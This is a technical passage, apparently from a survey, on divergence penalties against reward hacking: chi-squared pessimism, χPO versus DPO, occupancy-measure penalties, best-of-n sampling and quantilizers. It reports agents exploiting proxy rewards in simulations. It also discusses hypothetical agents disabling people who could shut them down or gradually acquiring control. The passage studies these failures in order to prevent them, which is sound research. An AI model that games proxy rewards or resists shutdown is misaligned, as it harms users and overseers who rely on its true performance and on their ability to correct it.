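Suppose people rate n responses drawn from Q, and a developer estimates the reward of each possible response by averaging its ratings. A response with probability Q(x) receives about nQ(x) ratings. If a single rating has variance σ², the estimated average reward of a policy P then has variance

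$$\sum_x P(x)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{nQ(x)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+\chi^2(P\|Q)\big).$$

A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes uncertainty about the policy's reward. In offline reinforcement learning, choosing a policy by a cautious estimate of its value is called pessimism.

Real reward models generalise from one response to another, so this exact formula does not apply to them. Instead, the earlier coverage bound limits the average reward error under P to ε√C_P, where ε² is the mean squared error under Q and C_P = 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient.

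That inequality leads to a guarantee in a few lines. Let P̂ be the policy that maximises the penalised proxy reward, and let P* be any other policy. For any positive β, ε√C is at most (β/2)C + ε²/(2β), so

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[r] &\ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C_{\hat P} - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}\\ &\ge \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[\hat r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C_{P^*} - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}\\ &\ge \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{P^*}} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C_{P^*} - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.\end{aligned}$$

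The first and third lines use the bound on the reward error, and the second holds because P̂ maximizes the penalized reward. Choosing β = ε/√C_{P*} makes the shortfall at most 2ε√C_{P*}.

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of P̂, only on that of P*, which is the single-policy guarantee introduced earlier. The argument fails for KL at the first line, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have a very large average density ratio, and the penalty is then much smaller than the possible reward error.

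### χPO: a change to one function

Huang and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons between responses, the form most preference data take. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which response a beats response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on such comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the KL solution, rearranged as r = β ln w plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore looks for the policy that maximises

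$$\sum \ln\sigma\big(\beta\ln w(a^+) - \beta\ln w(a^-)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons, a⁺ is the response people preferred and a⁻ is the one they rejected.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, replaces ln w in this formula with the link function

$$\phi(w) = w + \ln w.$$

It also clips the difference inside σ to [−2R_max, 2R_max], where the true reward lies between 0 and R_max. Otherwise the training procedure is the same.

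The two terms of the link function come from a mixed penalty, β(½χ² + KL), whose derivative with respect to w is w + ln w up to the factor β. The chi-squared term provides the pessimism, but on its own it would give every response below λ a density ratio of zero. One could then no longer infer from the policy how bad each of those responses is, and the rearrangement behind DPO would fail. The KL term keeps every probability positive because ln w goes to −∞ as w goes to zero. Huang and colleagues obtain the same guarantee with any positive KL weight up to that of the chi-squared term.

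Under the mixed KL and chi-squared penalty, density ratios in the optimal policy are at most 1 + R_max/β, whereas under KL alone they can reach exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. An order-two penalty therefore also limits the divergence of order infinity when rewards are bounded.

The main theorem covers n comparisons of responses drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, the policy that χPO learns falls short of a chosen P* by at most a constant times

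$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{P^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here Π is the set of policies the model can represent, and V bounds the reward differences those policies imply. The theorem assumes that Π contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. The proof follows the argument above but uses reward differences, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C_{P*}. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in Π. But the constants are too large for a developer to use the theorem to decide how much data to collect. With R_max = 4, the exponential factor alone is about 3,000. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a much better response wins nearly every comparison, so it is hard to estimate from the results how much better it is.

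The best β depends on C_{P*}, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids the need to know C_{P*}, but gives a weaker bound that contains C_{P*} instead of √C_{P*}.

The theorem also assumes that preferences come from a reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can represent their preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for such general preferences. Their alternative trains the policy against itself and requires a stronger form of coverage.

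### A case where KL fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. A safe response has probability 1/2 under Q and reward 1/2. Two rare responses, A and B, have probability 1/(2n) each, and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0.

With n comparisons, there is roughly a 14 percent chance that neither A nor B ever appears, in which case the learner cannot tell which of them is the good one. Suppose A is the good one and the learner guesses B. No method could reliably find A here, but a sensible one should still do about as well as the safe response, whose coverage coefficient is only 2.

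With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL policy produces B 96 percent of the time, and its true reward is 0.48 below the safe response's. With the same wrong reward, the mixed-penalty policy produces B only 0.5 percent of the time, and its true reward is 0.003 below the safe response's.

The KL policy also reduces the probability of the safe response from 50 percent to 4 percent, even though that response is common in the data and B never appears there. Several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses during training, and the example shows one way this can happen.

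A larger β considerably reduces KL's shortfall. At β = 0.145, the shortfall is about 0.03, which is close to 1/√n and so no worse than the rate the χPO theorem guarantees. The four-response example therefore rules out only small values of β. A more elaborate construction in the paper extends the lower bound to every β. A popular modification of DPO, which adds a term for imitating the reference, also fails under this construction.

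### Experiments with mixed penalties

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of post summaries, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4o judged each trained model's summary better than a baseline summary. The figures are averages over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
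|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row uses the standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that its performance drops less when the settings are poorly chosen. With β ten times too small, DPO becomes useless, while χPO still wins about half the time. This is partly because χPO restrains the policy more at the same β, as its lower KL divergence from the reference confirms. The table is therefore good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, but weak evidence that it produces better models once both methods are tuned. Huang and colleagues call χPO a theoretical algorithm in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper.

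*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mixed penalty. Its data include which response people preferred and an estimate of how much better that response is. Its method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of this rating gap from the difference inside DPO's σ, so the policy only has to learn what the ratings do not explain. With only a KL penalty, RDPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the worst-covered policy. Adding a chi-squared term makes the guarantee depend on the best policy's coverage instead, provided that the reference policy generated the data.

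However, Viano and colleagues found that the chi-squared term could make training numerically unstable. A likely reason is that density ratios for whole responses can be very large. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10 percent more likely, the ratio w is about 190 million, while ln w is only 19, and χPO's link function contains both. Clipping prevents a large w from dominating the loss, but a clipped comparison contributes no gradient, so the policy stops learning from it.

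### Correlated proxies

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reward model's squared error is small under Q. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy is correlated with the true reward under Q. Their assumption covers hand-written rewards, such as average speed in the traffic simulation, and allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in situations that never arise under Q.

Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes a proxy equal to minus the true reward, because nobody would regard it as a proxy. It also excludes a mediocre policy that still earns more true reward than the reference.

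Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_r and σ_r̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under Q. Write Δr and Δr̂ for the changes in their averages from Q to P. The main theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta\hat r}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(P\|Q)}\right).$$

A short proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under Q. Call the rescaled true reward u and the rescaled proxy v. Then v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with u. Averaging under P gives

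$$\mathbb{E}_P[v] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_P[u] + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbb{E}_P[e].$$

The average of e under P equals its covariance with w under Q, which is at most √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem. Some of the gain in proxy reward may come from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward, and χ² limits how much.

In the running example, let ordinary, good and exploit responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and −10. The proxy's correlation with the true reward under Q is then 0.47. For the KL policy in the first table of this section, the theorem limits the fall in average true reward to at most 1.02, and the actual fall is 0.69. For the chi-squared policy, the theorem guarantees a rise of at least 0.067, and the actual rise is 0.126.

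Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the average proxy reward minus σ_r̂·√((1 − ρ²)χ²). The penalty grows stronger as the proxy's correlation ρ weakens, and it is zero when the correlation is perfect. They caution that the theorem does not guarantee an improvement, because the bound's maximum may be zero, which the policy reaches by staying at Q.

For single responses, if the policy can realise any distribution over responses, w can be a linear function of the proxy with a small positive slope, as in the chi-squared solution when β is large. The true reward then rises by exactly ρ·σ_r·√χ². In an environment with many steps, there may be no policy that produces this w, because the policy chooses actions but the environment determines which states follow.

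### Occupancy measures instead of action distributions

When the policies act over many steps, P and Q in the theorem are occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. The usual KL penalty instead compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state and averages the result over the states visited.

Small differences in action probabilities can produce large differences in the states a policy reaches. If a policy takes some action with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the KL divergence at each step is only 0.37, but a state that requires ten such actions in a row becomes 357 times more likely.

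A simulation of insulin treatment shows the same effect. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. One optimised policy was close to the reference in every state and tended to give only slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a lower bound on true reward like the one in their theorem.

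For a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where earlier actions affect later states.

The experiments covered five settings, including the traffic and insulin simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy leaves out political costs. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The RLHF setting uses a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

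The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one that compares states only and one that compares states and actions.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
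| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy was worse than the reference. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the action penalties gave almost no improvement, while the occupancy penalties gave clear improvements.

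Switching from KL to chi-squared made much less difference than switching from action distributions to occupancy measures. Chi-squared was clearly better only in the gridworld, and KL had the best median in the pandemic simulation. In RLHF, the gap of 0.13 between the two was smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27.

Chi-squared looks more reliable. In RLHF, its runs had a standard deviation of only 0.07, and it generally worked over a wider range of penalty strengths. The state-only version of occupancy KL had a good median in traffic, about −1,340, but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The table understates how much reliability matters in practice, because the researchers picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

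### Pessimism at inference time

A developer can also optimise a proxy without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from Q and returns the one with the highest score. The density ratio of the resulting distribution to Q never exceeds n, so the coverage coefficient is at most n and the average reward error is at most ε√n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how n pulls in two directions. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, best-of-n falls short of P* by at most

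$$\frac{C_{P^*}\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

A larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as those of P*, which shrinks the first term. It is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second term. For some problems, the shortfall does grow like ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. Even the best n can leave a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable rate is ε. If ε is 0.01, these rates are about 0.046 and 0.01.

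Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, samples from the chi-squared solution without changing the model's weights. The procedure has two stages:

1. It draws n responses from Q, scores them, and finds the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages to 1 over the sample.
2. It draws new responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to this estimate of w. It returns the first one it accepts, or a fresh draw from Q if it has accepted none after n attempts.

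With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C_{P*}, the same form as the bound derived earlier for a chi-squared penalty.

The linear solution also makes rejection sampling practical. Accepting one response takes roughly as many draws as the largest density ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that ratio is at most 21 for the chi-squared solution but can reach 485 million for the KL solution.

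In this algorithm, β controls how far the output moves from Q, and n controls only how accurately the algorithm samples from its target. Huang and colleagues therefore call it scaling-monotonic. The theorem is slightly weaker than the term suggests. For a fixed β and large enough n, performance never drops below the guaranteed level, but it can still decline as n grows if it starts above that level.

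In the running example, best-of-n returns the exploit 63 percent of the time with 1,000 samples and almost always with 10,000. With inference-time pessimism at β = 1, the exploit rate settles at 0.6 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism levelled off. Inference-time pessimism is safer but needs somewhat more computation, with a sample size that grows like 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3), and the developer still has to tune β.

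### Weak references

These guarantees may help only when the reference model is already competent. If it writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes a correct proof has a coverage coefficient C of at least a million. With ε = 0.01, the bound 2ε√C on the shortfall is then at least 20, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

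The objection correctly identifies a limit, but the limit isn't specific to chi-squared. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that uses samples from Q and an imperfect reward model, and for any attainable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the algorithm falls short by at least ¼ε√C. A weaker penalty may do better on a particular problem, but it cannot remove this worst case.

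The reference also needs less competence than the objection suggests. If Q answers correctly one time in 20, a policy that always answers correctly and keeps the relative frequencies of the correct answers has a coverage coefficient of only 20. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.09. Q needs to produce good responses at a reasonable rate, but bad ones can be far more common.

The objection is still partly right, because these are worst-case results and some reward models remain accurate well beyond their training data. An exact proof checker, for example, has no error, so a coverage-based penalty would restrict the policy for no benefit. Like any limit on departure from Q, the guarantee is also relative. Taking P* = Q and β = ε shows only that the penalised policy is at most 2ε worse than Q.

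Developers can improve coverage if they can collect new comparisons during training. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, a 2026 conference paper, analyses two ways of choosing these comparisons and proves that both learn efficiently for a broad class of divergence penalties. One selects comparisons where the model is uncertain, and the other selects them based on how sensitive the learning process is to small changes.

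## Order infinity: quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

A chi-squared limit restrains the average density ratio, so one outcome can still become vastly more likely if it is rare enough. A limit on the divergence of order infinity, D_∞(P‖Q) ≤ c, rules this out by requiring w(x) ≤ e^c for every outcome. Writing q for e^(−c), the task is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_Q[w\,\hat r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{q},\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[w]=1.$$

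The best policy sets the ratio w to its maximum, 1/q, on the top fraction q of Q, ranked by proxy reward, and to 0 everywhere else. To check this, let t be the score at the cutoff, w* this solution and w any other permitted choice. Above t, w* is at least w, and below t it is at most w, so (w* − w)(r̂ − t) is never negative. Because w* and w both average to 1 under Q, the average of that product under Q is the difference between the two policies' expected proxy rewards. No permitted policy can therefore score higher.

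Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in a 2016 workshop paper and called it quantilization. A q-quantilizer is an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. If several outcomes tie at the cutoff, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to Q.

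In the running example, let the true rewards of ordinary, good and exploit responses be 0, 1 and −10.

| q | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.61 | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 | −10 |

These quantilizers are all Q conditioned on an event, so the divergence is ln(1/q) at every order and the table has only one divergence column. The KL-penalised policy from earlier sections has the same largest ratio as the 0.01-quantilizer and produces the exploit equally often, but only 40 percent of its responses are good, compared with 90 percent of the quantilizer's.

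### The cost guarantee

Suppose the proxy reward leaves out some cost C, which is never negative. Since w is at most 1/q,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[C] = \mathbb{E}_Q[w\,C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[C].$$

This is Taylor's first theorem. Applying it requires no knowledge of what the cost is, how large it can get or which outcomes are costly. If a human demonstrator does $1 of unnoticed damage per action on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most $100 per action on average. If the demonstrator causes a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand.

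The benefit grows much more slowly than the cost bound. If proxy scores are normally distributed under Q, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top hundredth 2.67 and the top thousandth 3.37, while the cost bound grows tenfold at each step.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when nothing else is known about the cost. Let k be the average cost under Q, and let P be any policy whose density ratio to Q reaches its largest value, W, at the outcome x*. If the cost is k/Q(x*) at x* and zero everywhere else, its average is k under Q and Wk under P. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest ratio, and for a given largest ratio the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward. If P can produce an outcome that Q never produces, the average cost under P has no upper bound.

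Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates both theorems as a lower bound on true reward. If the true reward is the proxy minus a non-negative cost, a q-quantilizer earns on average at least

$$m(q) - \frac{k}{q},$$

where m(q) is the average proxy score in the top fraction q. Differentiating shows how to choose q. If t(q) is the score at the cutoff, the best q satisfies q(m − t) = k, and the guarantee there equals t itself. For normally distributed scores and a k of 0.01 standard deviations, the best q is about 0.026 and guarantees 1.94 standard deviations above the average score, while q = 0.01 guarantees only 1.67. If k is at least the gap between the average score and the lowest possible score, the best q is 1, which means copying the reference.

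MIRI uses the cost bound to answer an old objection to satisficing, that an agent looking for a good-enough plan might build a maximiser because doing so is an effective way to satisfice. If building a maximiser has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The argument works only if building a maximiser is rare under the reference distribution. A distribution of human actions might qualify, but a distribution over arbitrary computer programs might contain many maximisers.

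### Repeated decisions

The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Ten independent decisions at q = 0.1 have a total D_∞ of 10·ln 10, so some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the reference distribution. If a disaster requires ten particular choices, each with probability 0.1 under the reference, it has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Its probability rises to 1 under the quantilizer if each of those choices is also the highest-scoring tenth of the options.

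The factor of 10¹⁰ applies to harms that depend on a combination of actions, such as gradually acquiring control of a system through individually ordinary steps. If the total cost is instead a sum of separate costs, one for each decision, each term grows by at most a factor of ten, and so does the total.

Quantilizing once over whole sequences restores the original guarantee but gives up some reward. If each decision contributes an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1, ten separate 0.1-quantilizers gain 17.5 in total. A single 0.1-quantilizer over sequences gains 5.5, because the total score has a standard deviation of only √10. To gain 17.5, the single quantilizer needs a q of about one in 26 million. This allows cost to increase by a factor of up to about 26 million, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the factor separate quantilization allows.

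*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies random choice to states instead of actions. In the simplest case, an agent can remain in any state it reaches, but the reward it observes is wrong in some of them. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. If N states qualify and b of those are corrupt, with a true reward of zero, the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − b/N). For example, if δ is 0.8 and 5 of 100 qualifying states are corrupt, this lower bound is 0.76. An agent that maximises observed reward may instead settle in a corrupt state and receive no true reward. The guarantee is weaker in environments where the agent must spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states, and it fails if the corrupt states have such high observed rewards that only they reach the threshold.

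### Kosoy's quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy's answer to the sequential problem is to limit the density ratio between the states that two policies visit. P and Q are now the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, counting states only. The objective in Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \eta\,e^{D_\infty(P\|Q)}.$$

The penalty comes from the same worst-case argument as before. Each state has an unknown, non-negative cost, and the average cost under the reference policy is at most η. In the worst case, the cost is zero everywhere except the state with the largest ratio of new to reference probability, and the average cost under the new policy is η·exp(D_∞). If a policy could visit states in any proportions, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer and the objective would be Carey's m(q) − k/q with η in place of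 k. In a real environment, the rules for moving between states restrict which distributions are possible, so the best policy usually has no such simple description.

Suppose the state in the ten-choice example records which choices the agent has made. A policy whose largest state ratio is 10 then reaches the disaster state at most ten times as often as the reference does, however many decisions come before it.

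Quantilal policies, as Kosoy calls the solutions, share several properties with ordinary optimal policies in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some quantilal policy is always Markov, meaning that it chooses actions using only the current state and the time. This is because, given a policy that uses the whole history, we can average its action probabilities for each state and time over the histories that lead there. The averaged policy visits each state as often as the original does, so it has the same objective value. If the discount is geometric, with each step counting for a fixed fraction of the one before, some quantilal policy depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose randomly between actions.

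Kosoy computes an exact solution with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Its unknowns are φ(s, a), the discounted share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, and the value V of the objective. Linear equations require the visits to each state to match the arrivals from other states. The program then maximises V subject to

$$V \le \sum_{s',a}\hat r(s')\,\phi(s',a) - \frac{\eta}{Q(s)}\sum_a \phi(s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ with } Q(s)>0,$$

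and forbids any visit to a state that the reference never reaches. The state with the largest ratio gives the tightest inequality, which is how a linear program can represent a maximum. Finally, dividing φ(s, a) by the total for the state s gives the policy.

Computing a quantilal policy is thus not fundamentally harder than computing an optimal one, but the program requires a complete model of the environment. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the length of the text for a language model whose state is all the text so far. The bound also covers only costs assigned to individual states, so protecting against a harmful sequence requires states that record the sequence, which increases the number of states further.

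### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in versions of three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimiser could exploit. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive out of a valley quickly but received a reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot had to stay up and move forward but received a reward for leaning forward. In the Atari game Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

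People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for pinball. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. All the quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and pinball, quantilizing did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

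This pattern is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests. The cost guarantee applied only in pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only be negative. But lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy score in pinball, so it was a poor test of whether the guarantee matters. This may be partly because there was so little data. The top 1 percent of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. Imitation also introduces errors, and a network trained on the top demonstrations can take actions that no demonstrator took. Its density ratio may then exceed 1/q, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

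### When quantilization is the right response

Taylor's guarantee assumes that outcomes can be much worse than the proxy suggests but not much better. Carey varies this assumption. If hidden benefits are capped at c instead of zero, quantilization still has the best guarantee, but the bound falls by a further (1/q − 1)c. If only hidden losses are capped, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy outright or copying the reference. If neither is capped, only copying the reference gives any guarantee.

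The last result holds because any policy other than Q makes some outcomes less likely. One of those outcomes might have had an enormous hidden benefit that offset an equally enormous hidden loss elsewhere, so that Q did fine on average. For example, a human who reviews a plan before carrying it out may be preventing disasters that the proxy never measures. If quick plans score higher, a quantilizer reviews its plans less often than the human does.

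The main disagreement is over whether Taylor's assumption suits real tasks. An AI system acting freely in the world could have huge unforeseen effects, good or bad, which favours imitation. The assumption may fit a limited task better, provided that the designers need only a modest improvement on the demonstrator and that the demonstrations or the proxy include everything important. The proxy must also rise steeply enough near the top to justify the extra risk. If every high-scoring action is harmful, the proxy is at fault and no choice of q helps.

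One critic considers quantilizers a failure because they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. According to the critic, researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and had generally found that approach unsatisfactory. The equivalence is roughly right, but a short output is not enough for safety. A quantilizer uses its few bits to choose among samples from the reference distribution, and the cost guarantee comes from that reference. What the agent can achieve also depends on the reference. If one human plan in a hundred is excellent, 6.6 bits are plenty. If the task needs a plan that humans would produce once in a billion attempts, finding it means accepting a billionfold increase in the cost bound.

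Another objection is that an agent with modest goals, such as making only a few trillion paperclips, may still disable people who could shut it down. Quantilization relies on such actions being rare under the reference distribution rather than on modest goals, and it offers little protection if q is so small that these actions fill the top fraction.

Some researchers would cut off the top of the distribution as well as the bottom. A quantilizer includes the highest scores, which are the most likely to be errors if the proxy becomes less accurate at higher scores. In the running example, discarding the top 0.1 percent of responses and sampling from the next 1 percent always gives a good response. The largest ratio is still 100, so the worst-case guarantee is no better, and the proxy reward is lower. The improvement comes from knowing where the errors are. If exploits made up 0.2 percent of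 Q, the same procedure would return one 10 percent of the time.

If the distributions of the true reward and the error are fully known, there is no need to randomise, because one can calculate the best percentile and always choose it. That calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the tails, but it explains why lowering q does not always help, even on average. A quantilizer accepts anything that scores above a threshold, so with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues consider, its expected true reward returns to the reference's average as q shrinks to zero.

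### Divergences of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling, which is far more common in practice, also limits the largest density ratio. It returns one of n draws from Q, so its cost is at most the total cost of all n draws, which averages n times the expected cost under Q. D_∞ is therefore at most ln n for every reward and every Q.

The other orders follow from looking at ranks. Let u be the fraction of Q that scores below a response. If scores are continuous, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under Q. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n, so its density, which is also its density ratio, is

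$$w(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

Integrating the α-th power gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha] = \int_0^1 n^\alpha u^{\alpha(n-1)}\,du = \frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}, \qquad D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

| Order | Formula | Continuous scores, n = 16 | Running example, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 ln((n+1)/(2√n)) | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| 1 | ln n − (n−1)/n | 1.84 | 1.42 |
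| 2 | ln(n²/(2n−1)) | 2.11 | 1.91 |
| ∞ | ln n | 2.77 | 2.77 |

For large n, the divergence of any fixed positive order α is about ln n − (ln α)/(α − 1). KL divergence is therefore about one nat below the order-infinity value of ln n, and the order-two divergence is about 0.69 nats below it. So a small KL divergence rules out a huge density ratio for best-of-n, though not for the heavy-tailed mixtures described under order one.

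Mroueh uses the same density to calculate other divergences. Chi-squared is (n−1)²/(2n−1), the squared Hellinger distance is 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1), and total variation is n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)). For n = 16 these are 7.26, 1.06 and 0.78. The reverse KL divergence, of Q from P, is n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 for n = 16. It is large because best-of-16 almost never returns a response from the lower ranks. A quantilizer never returns one, which makes its reverse KL divergence infinite.

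The rank formula also explains why best-of-n limits the effect of large errors in the score. Writing n·u^(n−1) as n·exp((n−1) ln u) shows that best-of-n is the optimal policy under a KL penalty when the reward is ln u and β is 1/(n−1). Since ln u is at most zero, the ratio cannot exceed n. Doubling the exploit's proxy score made the exploit dominate under the ordinary KL penalty, but it has no effect under best-of-n because the exploit already ranked first.

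### Equalities and upper bounds

Many papers used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a language model it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, the probability that the policy returns the better response approaches 1, so its KL divergence approaches ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit.

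The formula overestimates the divergence when some responses have substantial probability under Q. Each such response occupies a range of ranks, and its density ratio is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that range. Averaging ratios is a form of data processing, so it cannot raise the divergence. Mroueh uses this argument to prove that the formulas are upper bounds at every order, including when different responses have equal rewards. They are exact if every response has a different reward and the distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so it never meets these conditions exactly.

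Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula for best-of-n sampling is too high by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two draws from Q are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers, but it can be far off for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Once n is much larger than 1/Q(x) for the best response x, the error grows like ln(n·Q(x)).

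For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the selected response's probability under Q. It never exceeds the usual formula, and for the two-response example with large n it correctly gives ln 2. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but nobody has proved it.

### Best-of-n and the quantilizer with the same ratio

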